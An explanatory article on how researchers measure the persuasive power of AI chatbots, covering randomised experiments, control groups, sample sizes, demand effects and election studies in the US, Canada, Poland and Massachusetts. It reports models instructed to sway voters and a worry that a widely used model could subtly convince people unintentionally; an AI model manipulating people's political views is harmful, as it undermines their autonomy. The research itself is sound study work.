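# Measuring the persuasive power of AI systems: experiments, A/B tests and election data

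## What does it mean to measure how persuasive an AI system is?

Measuring how persuasive an AI system is means estimating how much its communication changes people's beliefs, stated attitudes or behaviour. Social scientists have long run experiments to find out how well persuasion works, and they now also test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can argue either side of a question with as many people at once as their operator can reach. Researchers have to decide which kind of change to count and what to compare it with, and much of the disagreement about AI persuasion comes from different choices on these two points.

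Some of the interest in these measurements goes back to a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 25 October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it overtook people in general intelligence, which might lead to "very strange outcomes" (the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post). A week later, Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, quoted commentators who disagreed about the prediction. One called the fears misplaced and another thought some systems were already that persuasive, but neither cited a measurement. By December 2025 the trade publication The Decoder had concluded, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), that the year had proved him right.

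AI developers want to measure persuasiveness so they can judge a model's risks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have published tests. Governments want such measurements too. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI, worked with several universities on experiments with 76,977 participants, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). One question was whether the owners of the largest models would gain a persuasive advantage over everyone else. Campaigns have a more practical interest, since some in the United States now use chatbots to text with voters. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells such a service, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages that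 year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

### Belief, stated attitude and behaviour

After a café owner talks for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a higher minimum wage, she may believe something new, for instance that earlier increases led to few job losses. She may give a different answer in a survey on whether the minimum wage should go up. She may sign a petition, or vote for a candidate who promises the increase. Any of these can happen without the others. She could accept the point about jobs and still oppose the increase because of her own payroll, or she could sign the petition because she already agreed and nobody had asked her before.

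Most experiments on AI persuasion record only the stated attitude, which is easy to collect but the least settled of the three. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind most easily at that moment. A café owner who has just spent ten minutes reading arguments for a rise has many considerations on one side fresh in her mind, which may explain some of the change in her answer. Zaller's later reassessment of his theory, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), also cites evidence from Gabriel Lenz that party leaders can get their supporters to adopt a position on a major issue, but that the supporters then give it little weight when they choose whom to vote for.

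An AI's effect on people's opinions can differ from its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two studies, about 20 more people in every hundred signed than in a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. But the instructions that worked best on opinion did not work best on signing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's stated opinions but the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16 signers per hundred. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists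 call getting existing supporters to act mobilisation, and a campaign may care about it more than about changing minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour across 15 experimental conditions in one study and 8 strategies in the other. With so few data points, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result rules out treating a shift on an opinion scale as a ready substitute for a shift in behaviour.

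### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message cannot change the mind of someone who never receives it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, described opinion change in two steps, with a person first receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. His 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* made this model famous, though he has acknowledged that it draws on earlier work.

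The teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that receiving a message means being exposed to it and understanding it, which is more likely for people who are more engaged with the issue. People who receive a message tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. This means the people who are easiest to reach are often also the best able to resist. For example, a free-market voter who follows the news will recognise the minimum-wage chatbot's case as the other side's. One who ignores politics may find it sensible, but is much less likely to be in the conversation.

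The two steps multiply:

chance of a changed mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this to AI and noted that nearly all the research measures only the second factor. Researchers pay participants to sit through the conversation, whereas a campaign has to win, and often buy, each voter's attention. The first factor can be very small. Deseret News (2026) reported that a political action committee hired the firm Convos to text more than a million voters before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. The firm's chatbot had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly one for every hundred people texted.

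### Turning a conversation into a number

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns each to talk to either the minimum-wage chatbot or a chatbot about gardening. This is a randomised experiment. The people who talk about gardening are the control group, the participants whom nobody tries to persuade. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with a higher minimum wage from 0 to 100. If the average is 62 in the minimum-wage group and 55 in the control group, the treatment effect is 7 points.

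A control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People answer differently when they see a question twice, read the news in between, or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A simple before-and-after comparison counts all of these changes as the chatbot's effect. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the conversations.

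"Percentage point" has two meanings in this field. It can mean one step on a 0–100 scale, as here, or one per cent of people, as when support rises by 7 points, from 50% to 57% of participants. An average also does not show how the change is spread. An average shift of 7 points on the scale could mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest did not move.

In March 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a very similar experiment, except that their chatbot, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argued *against* raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The share of people opposing the increase was 12.5 percentage points higher among those who talked to the chatbot than in the control group, which watched an unrelated 30-second video. Participants gave their answers on a five-step agreement scale, and the conversations shifted answers by 0.43 steps, or about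 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

A different sample of participants would have given a somewhat different estimate. The 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, which for the 12.5-point estimate is about 9 to 16 points. The interval accounts only for this sampling variation, so it would not show whether people who take paid online surveys are easier to persuade than the average voter.

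Campaigns and companies more often run A/B tests, which compare two or more versions of a message to pick the better one. The people behind the minimum-wage chatbot might open with a line about rent for half the phone numbers on their list and a line about small businesses for the other half, then count replies. If they assign the lines at random, the test is a true experiment. But it often lacks a control group, so it can show that the rent line gets more replies even when neither line changes anyone's opinion. If the campaign instead tries one line this week and the other next week, it can't separate the effect of the line from the effect of the timing.

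In an observational study, the researcher doesn't assign people to groups. She might find that people who chose to ask a chatbot about the minimum wage are more in favor of raising it than people who never asked, but they may have asked because they already favored a raise. A natural experiment tries to avoid this problem by using an event that separates people into groups almost at random, such as an outage that cuts off the chatbot in one region. Election results alone are not enough to measure an AI system's effect. The candidate whom the Convos texts supported in Wisconsin won by a large margin, but might have won by the same margin without them.

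People's ratings of how persuasive a message is rarely match its measured effect. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for using roughly this kind of rating to assess the persuasion risk of its o1 model in 2024. Anthropic's test from the same year asked people for their own opinion before and after they read an argument, which measures actual changes in opinion, though Chen and colleagues found other parts of its design unclear.

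### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims about how persuasive AI is usually refer to one of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

| Quantity | The comparison behind it | For the minimum-wage chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect per conversation | People who talked to the AI against a control group | How far one chat moves the average participant |
| Advantage over human persuaders | People who talked to the AI against people who talked to a human | How much further the chatbot moves them than a canvasser would |
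| Effect on an electorate | The whole public with the AI campaign against the same public without it | How many votes change in a referendum on the wage |
| Persuasion ceiling | The best possible persuader against none | The furthest that anything could move these people in such a chat |

The minimum-wage experiment shows how far the first two rows can differ. Chen and colleagues compared the chatbot with a real 30-second campaign advertisement, which raised opposition by 9.7 points. The chatbot also had a large effect, but it had no clear advantage over the advertisement, because the confidence interval for its 2.6-point lead includes zero.

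An AI's advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, using a 0–100 agreement scale. The AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, by 4.6. Its own effect was about 13 points in both comparisons, so the lead shrank because the debaters were more persuasive than the workers. Measured advantages also go out of date quickly. A year after the minimum-wage experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants and found that they did outperform standard campaign advertisements.

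Altman's "superhuman" belongs in the second row of the table, and the debater result supports it for text conversations with strangers. That is a narrower claim than the word may suggest. The AI's effect stayed larger than the human persuaders' over time, but most of it faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their opinion studies five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up, was 14% for the AI and 5% for the humans.

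The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people receive the message. Suppose a minimum-wage campaign texts a million people, one in a hundred replies, as in Wisconsin, and each conversation works as well as the one in the 2025 experiment. Then about 1,250 people, or 0.125% of those texted, would change their stated opinion. This estimate doesn't account for the effect fading or for how people eventually vote. The net effect also depends on what the conversations replace and what the other side does. Persuading a voter who would otherwise have heard the same case from a volunteer adds little to the total, and a chatbot run by the employers' lobby could offset some of the campaign's gains.

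The total effect could be very different if people talked to the persuader every day and no campaign had to reach them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried about a model that the whole world talks to and that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because a small effect per conversation might add up over thousands of conversations. The experiments described so far can't show whether it does, because in each of them the researchers instructed the model to persuade and each participant had only one or a few conversations with it.

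The ceiling is the hardest of the four to measure. The best persuader in an experiment shows that the ceiling is at least that high, but an untested persuader might do better. The limit of the scale can also be mistaken for a limit on persuasion, since a participant who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5, however good the argument. The AI's lead over humans in the 2026 contest was 8.7 points among participants who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who started fairly high, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that lack of room explains part of the difference. Any ceiling also applies only to particular people under particular conditions, so the most that a stranger can achieve in fourteen minutes of text may be far less than a trusted assistant could achieve in a year.

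## How does a randomised persuasion experiment work?

From October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest between AI models and human persuaders that included every step of a typical persuasion experiment. Before collecting data, they preregistered the study by putting on record which comparisons they would make and how they would analyse them. Preregistration keeps researchers from trying many analyses and reporting whichever looks best.

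Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and earned about £12 an hour. Each participant first answered three questions, on a 0–100 scale, about their opinion of one of ten British policy proposals. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. The order matters because the first answers are only useful if the persuader can't yet have influenced them.

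The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Participant and persuader then took turns typing, for between two and ten turns. Some experiments set a longer minimum. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested whether a warning makes people harder to persuade, required participants to complete at least three exchanges.

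After the conversation, participants answered the same three questions again, and these answers were the main outcome. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back to answer once more. Of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed a policy, 2,782 responded. Chen and colleagues got a similar share back, 3,412 out of 5,198, five weeks after an experiment on immigration.

### From answers to an estimate

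Subtracting the control group's average closing opinion from the persuaded group's already gives a fair estimate of the treatment effect, and the opening opinion makes it more precise. Researchers use it by fitting an equation to everybody's answers:

closing opinion = a + b × treatment + c × opening opinion + error

"Treatment" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. The number b is the treatment effect, the average gap in closing opinion between people in the treatment and control groups who started with the same opinion. The number c measures how much closing opinions vary with opening ones. If c is 0.8, someone who started 10 points above another person in the same group will finish 8 points above them on average. The number a is the predicted closing opinion of a control participant who started at 0, and the error term covers everything else that affected a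 person's answer.

Suppose that, by chance, the people who talk to the minimum-wage chatbot start out 2 points more supportive of the increase than those who talk about gardening. With c at 0.8, the groups would finish 1.6 points apart even without any persuasion, so the equation subtracts 1.6 points from the final difference between them.

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a longer version that includes the policy under discussion, since some proposals are more popular than others, and the number of conversations the participant had already held. It also allows for the tendency of answers from one participant, or from people who met the same persuader, to be similar. The 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, which are less informative about debaters in general than one conversation each with 1,030 debaters would be. Researchers shouldn't adjust for anything that the persuader could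 have affected. For instance, if liking the chatbot is part of how people come to agree with it, adjusting for how much participants liked it would remove part of the effect.

### How many participants it takes

People's opinions differ a lot to begin with. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was about 26 points before the conversation and 27 after it. Take 30 as a round and slightly pessimistic figure. The standard error, which describes how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is then

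standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the estimate. If opening and closing answers have a correlation of 0.8, opening answers account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in closing answers. Adjusting for opening answers then reduces the standard deviation from 30 to 30 × √0.36 = 18 points, and the standard error to about 0.8 points.

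Researchers planning an experiment usually aim for 80% power. This means that if the true difference is as large as they suppose, they will detect it four times out of five, in the sense that the confidence interval excludes zero. The number they need is

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

| Correlation of opening and closing answers | Remaining standard deviation | Standard error, 1,000 per group | People per group to detect 1 point |
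| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No opening question | 30 | 1.34 | 14,100 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 1.16 | 10,600 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 0.80 | 5,100 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.58 | 2,700 |

Showing that a chatbot persuades at all takes far fewer people than telling two persuaders apart. Detecting a 7-point effect takes only about 290 people per group without an opening question and about 100 with a good one. Two persuaders may both have large effects that differ only slightly, and halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. An experiment with a few hundred participants can therefore give convincing evidence about whether AI persuades but be nearly useless for ranking AI models.

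These assumptions are close to what happens in practice. Elite debaters had about 1,000 conversations, and the AI's lead over them was 4.6 points, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. That implies a standard error just under 0.8.

Averaging the answers to several questions also helps, because misreading one question then matters less. The three-question averages in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that every question gave the same ranking of who is more in favour. Unreliable answers can't correlate strongly with anything, so using a single vague question would also lose much of the benefit of asking beforehand.

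### What the control group does

The size of a treatment effect depends on what the control group does while the others talk to the minimum-wage chatbot.

If the control group chats with an AI about gardening, both groups spend several minutes typing to a machine, so any effect of doing so cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of the whole minimum-wage conversation, including the effect of just thinking about the subject for ten minutes. Chen and colleagues used an unrelated video instead, which is quicker and simpler. But the groups then differ in effort as well as content, and people may be more likely to abandon a long chat than a short video.

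The control group could also discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot instructed not to take sides. This comparison measures the effect of the advocacy alone. It excludes the effect of a balanced discussion, which might change opinions by, for example, telling people that earlier increases led to few job losses. A campaign deciding whether to deploy a chatbot would want the gardening control, since most voters would not otherwise have such a conversation. The balanced control measures how much an instruction to persuade adds to the effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about the issue.

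Some experiments have no neutral group. In one of six experiments that Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated for *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, half the participants read a favourable text about genetically modified organisms and half read an unfavourable one. The gap of 14 to 18 points between the groups, on a 0–100 scale, combines the effects of both texts, so it doesn't show how much effect either had. In the AI literacy study, everyone talked to a persuasive AI and only the warning varied, so the comparison measures the effect of the warning, not the effect of the AI.

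The control group matters less when comparing two persuaders. Its average is subtracted from both persuaders' results, so it cancels out when one is compared with the other. The AI's lead over the debaters would therefore be 4.6 points whatever the control group's average was.

### Averages and head counts

Researchers also have to choose between averaging participants' ratings and counting supporters. If a supporter is anyone with a rating above 50, a participant who moves from 20 to 40 raises the average without changing the count, while one who moves from 49 to 51 adds a supporter but barely affects the average.

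The share of supporters and the average score can rank messages differently. When Chen and colleagues pooled results from three issues, campaign advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by practically the same amount. But the advertisements raised the average on the five-step scale by 0.059 steps more than the chatbot did, a small gap but larger than chance would easily produce.

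Head counts are easier to relate to votes, but they discard information. If opinions form a bell curve around the midpoint, counting supporters takes about 57% more participants to detect the same shift. The count also depends heavily on where people start, because a 7-point shift moves many more people across the midpoint when most start near it than when most start at the ends of the scale.

The referees' reports that *Nature* published on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* by David Rand and colleagues (2025) discuss these choices. The experiment concerned the 2024 US presidential election and used a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. One referee asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint, since a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, questioned the scale itself, because an answer of 50 could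 mean equal liking for both candidates, equal dislike, or no interest in either. They granted that the scale might approximate a vote, which is also a choice between the two.

Another referee objected to the number of outcomes. The supplement contained more than 40 statistical models, and even if none of the effects existed, 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two false positives on average. The referee asked for a correction for multiple testing, or at least a clear label on the exploratory results.

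### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is a poor way to predict how well it will persuade, although it is much cheaper than running an experiment. In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message with the higher ratings was the more effective one in only 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

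Ratings help a campaign choose between messages only if the messages with higher ratings also change minds more. People who defend ratings point out that participants who rate a message highly tend to change their minds more, but that is a correlation between people, not between messages. Suppose the minimum-wage campaign tries one argument about rent and another about small businesses. For either argument, trusting participants may give higher ratings than suspicious ones and also move further, which would produce that correlation. Yet the rent argument could have an average rating of 70 and move people by 4 points, while the small-business argument has a rating of 60 and moves them by 8. A campaign that relied on ratings would then choose the rent argument, even though it is less persuasive.

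Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked people who work in politics, and members of the public, to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). The professionals did no better than the public (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024), and neither group did much better than chance.

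*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that favourable views of a message and its power to persuade often go together, but that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Ratings given after a conversation have a further problem, because the outcome can influence them. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants which techniques a fundraiser had used on them, the AI scored higher than professional canvassers on all 14 questions. The researchers suspect that the AI's higher scores partly reflected participants' general sense of having been convinced.

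### What can go wrong, and how to check

Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Persuasion experiments seem vulnerable to this, because someone who is asked about the minimum wage both before and after a chatbot argues for raising it can guess what the study is testing. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as expected did not change them consistently.

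*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a 2019 blog post, offered a less comforting explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result: people may not have given the answers they thought researchers wanted because they weren't reading carefully. Inattention can't be the full explanation in an experiment with a large effect, since a message has no effect on people who ignore it. But a long conversation holds people's attention better than a survey paragraph does, and attentive people are the ones who could work out the experiment's purpose. Mummolo and Peterson's result is therefore reassuring about chatbot experiments, but it doesn't rule out the problem.

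Other checks point the same way:

- Researchers can openly ask some participants to answer higher and others lower, and see how far a wish to please could push the result. Reviewing such methods, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that they work well, that good design is normally enough, and that the likely impact of demand effects is limited.
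- In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, official records identified the 28% of participants who said they had voted but hadn't. These people were evidently willing to give a flattering answer, yet the treatment effects among them were nearly the same as among truthful participants.
- Telling participants that a chatbot intends to persuade them made it less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. If people were mainly trying to oblige, one would expect the reverse.

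Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect still present after five to ten months is hard to attribute to politeness. That argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The follow-up can't show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion and how much was politeness, because real persuasion fades and politeness would too.

Dropout can undo the random assignment. If opponents of a higher minimum wage get annoyed and close the window, those who stay will be more in favour even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind. Researchers can check for this by comparing dropout rates between groups, along with the initial opinions of the people who left. In the contest with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after meeting their partner. In two of the four studies, people who had met a human left more often than the rest.

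When dropout differs between groups, researchers can estimate how much it could have biased the result, using a method from the economist David Lee. Suppose 1,000 people start in each group, and 950 finish in the control group but only 900 in the minimum-wage group. The control group then has 50 extra finishers whose counterparts in the other group left, but nobody knows which 50 they are. The researcher therefore calculates the effect twice, first without the 50 control participants with the lowest final opinion scores, then without the 50 with the highest. With a standard deviation of 30, each removal moves the control average by about 3.4 points, so a 7-point effect could be between about 3.6 and 10.4. This assumes that the chatbot drives some people away but doesn't keep anyone who would otherwise have left. The range is wider than the confidence interval from sampling alone. For the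 AI's lead over human persuaders, where dropout differed much less, both ends of the range stayed above zero.

The opening question can distort the result. A participant who answered 40 at the start may answer 40 again 15 minutes later to be consistent. Researchers test for this by leaving out the opening question for a random part of the sample. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six such experiments, which found no significant bias. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. The effect was smaller with an opening question in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the median change was a reduction of about 20%.

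Jordan and colleagues still recommend the opening question for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss, though this depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the worked example with 1,000 people per group, the opening question makes the estimate more accurate overall only if it shrinks the effect by less than about 1.1 points, or 15% of a 7-point effect. A larger sample lowers that threshold, since more participants reduce the noise but not the bias. The case for asking is much stronger when the researcher is comparing two persuaders. If a 1-point lead shrinks to 0.8 while the standard error falls by 40%, the lead is still easier to detect. AI persuasion experiments with opening questions may therefore understate the effect somewhat, though Jordan and colleagues tested short texts and changes of wording, and a long conversation could behave differently.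 *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* also points out that extra questions can lead participants to drop out, and the expected gain in precision assumes no such loss.

Inattentive participants mostly make effects look too small. If one person in five never reads the chatbot's messages, an effect of 7 points on those who do will be measured as 5.6. Jordan and colleagues put six quality checks in their online surveys and excluded anyone who failed at least two, which removed 38 people from the Prolific panel and 681 from the Lucid panel. Such checks should come before the conversation, because a chatbot that bores or engages people could affect who passes afterwards.

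Participants who use AI to answer are harder to catch. Someone who has a chatbot write their side of the conversation may never take in the arguments, in which case their final answer is weak evidence about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and had GPT-4 judge whether participants were engaged. Neither measure would reliably stop an AI agent that operates the browser and types its own replies.

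Everyone in these experiments volunteered, usually for money. Prolific participants in Jordan and colleagues' study took a median of 30 surveys a month. The median was 2 in AmeriSpeak, a panel that people can join only if its organisers select them at random. All six experiments worked on Prolific, AmeriSpeak and Lucid, but the effect sizes varied. Without an opening question, placing an opioid clinic further from people's homes raised support by 11 points in AmeriSpeak, 7 on Prolific and 5 on Lucid. For the texts on genetically modified organisms, the effect was largest on Prolific. Frequent survey-takers were not consistently easier or harder to persuade.

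Even a random panel includes only people who agreed to join. A referee of Rand's study suspected that people willing to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, although their AI kept its lead over humans in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups. Those subgroups, divided by age, politics and so on, include only volunteers and not the people who saw the invitation and ignored it.

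## How far do conversations with AI move people's opinions and choices?

Voters' opinions of candidates for national office should be hard for a chatbot to change, because most voters have already heard a lot about them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, with experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *Nature* published the referees' reports on this study, which was by David Rand's team.

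The US experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 participants. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, and wrote a few sentences about it. Each then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with an AI instructed to win support for one of the two candidates. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the AI supported and whether the conversation was about policy or character. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a Perplexity search tool, had access to the participant's earlier answers and could look up current facts before replying. Participants' first messages were short, averaging about 32 words in the US, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland.

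The researchers told the US participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its real instructions only at the debriefing. Nature Asia (2025) describes the participants as knowing that the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match the US materials. Disclosing a chatbot's intent made it less persuasive in the transparency experiment described earlier, so a campaign that had to disclose its chatbot's purpose might get a smaller effect than the one measured here.

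### Effects on candidates and votes

| Experiment | Participants compared | Comparison | Difference on a 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US president | 2,306 | Pro-Trump AI against pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 766 | Pro-Poilievre AI against pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki AI against pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
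| Massachusetts, undecided or moderate | 193 | Vote-yes AI against vote-no AI | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | Vote-yes AI against control AI | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | Vote-no AI against control AI | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only the participants whose AI had the standard instructions. With the other versions included, the Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one had 2,118.

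None of the three election experiments had a control group, so each gap combines the effects of two opposing AIs. If both effects were equally large, each AI moved its participants by only about 1.4 points in the US and about 5 in Canada and Poland. By comparison, the AI moved opinions about British policies by about 13 points.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a larger US shift, of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI. That figure leaves out people who already agreed with the AI, most of whom had little room to move. It also compares answers before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 100 can only move down, so part of the change may be random variation in people's answers.

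Conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about personal qualities. In the US, the regression results imply a gap between the two AIs of about 3.8 points after policy conversations and about 1.9 points after conversations about personal qualities. The choice of model made no detectable difference in the Canadian experiment, which used models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families, or in the Polish one, which used GPT and DeepSeek. But the Canadian experiment had fewer than 150 people talking to each model on each side, so its comparison of DeepSeek with GPT could have missed a difference of 6 points.

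The researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI than after talking to the pro-Trump AI, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points lower. In Canada, the equivalent differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. In Poland, they were 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in the first round, and larger for the run-off.

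When referees doubted the Harris–Trump scale, Rand and his colleagues pointed to these answers. The vote question also offered third candidates and abstention, and answers still shifted by a similar amount. That is a good reply, though participants were still describing a hypothetical vote.

In the US, each AI was also meant to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to. Supporters who talked to their own candidate's AI ended up about 2 points more likely to vote, on a 0–100 scale, than those who talked to the opposing AI, with larger gains among people who were not already certain to vote. Neither AI detectably discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. In Canada, neither AI had a clear effect on how likely its candidate's supporters were to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

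### Why a ballot measure moved people more

The Massachusetts experiment ran in the week before the November 2024 election with 501 participants. People who strongly opposed or strongly supported the psychedelics measure talked either to an AI that argued against their view or to a control AI. Comparing the two gives a treatment effect for each group, and both effects are larger than the estimated 1.4 points per AI in the presidential experiment. Attitudes towards legalising drugs in general also moved, but by less, and attitudes towards legalising cannabis did not move detectably. If participants had simply wanted to please the researchers by sounding more or less liberal about drugs, their answers on cannabis should have shifted too.

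Zaller's idea that people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind could explain the difference. As an invented example, suppose a voter has only four considerations about psychedelics, averaging 20 out of 100, and the chatbot adds two worth 80 each. The new average is (4 × 20 + 2 × 80) ÷ 6 = 40, a shift of 20 points. If another voter has forty considerations about Trump, also averaging 20, two equally strong additions raise the average to only (40 × 20 + 2 × 80) ÷ 42 ≈ 23, a shift of 3 points. The second voter moves less because the new arguments are averaged with more existing considerations, so the same chatbot could look much more persuasive on one question than on another.

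Some of the data fit this account. Politically involved people, who presumably know more about the candidates, changed their opinions less in all the experiments. Opinions in the US were also more fixed than those in Canada and Poland. People's initial opinions and which AI they talked to accounted for 94% of the variation in final opinions in the US, compared with 79% in the other two countries.

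Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small US effect. One is that people had been exposed to more information about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Another is that the US had a two-party contest, which may leave fewer people open to switching. The US AI also had a confusing task when it talked to the other candidate's supporters, because it had to promote its own candidate while discouraging them from voting. Finally, many Americans started at 0 or 100, so a chatbot arguing for the candidate they already supported could not move them further. The experiments also differed in country, date and instructions, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Separating them would take an experiment in which the same AI argues for famous and obscure candidates to similar voters.

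The choice of topic may also have lowered the effects. Participants discussed whatever mattered most to them, which the researchers had expected to make the AI more persuasive. After a referee raised the issue, the researchers accepted that it could have made the AI less persuasive, because people may already know most of the arguments about the topic they care about most.

### How much remained after a month

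Of the US participants, 1,936 (84%) answered again, on average 41 days later. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of the immediate effect on candidate preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't answer again had returned to their original position. They based these estimates on whether the people who moved most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point when they answered again.

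This method has a weakness. People's answers wobble even when their opinions don't. Suppose a voter whose settled position is 70 carelessly answers 60 at the start, then 70 after the chat and 70 again a month later. She appears to have moved 10 points and kept all of it, though the AI did nothing. Adjusting for the opening answer, as the researchers did, doesn't remove the problem. If three answers all measure the same stable opinion with equal amounts of random error, and any two of them have a correlation of r, the method gives a persistence of

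r ÷ (1 + r)

When r is 0.9, that is 47%, even without any persuasion. Lin and colleagues' simulations supporting the method don't show this because they treat the opening answer as free of error.

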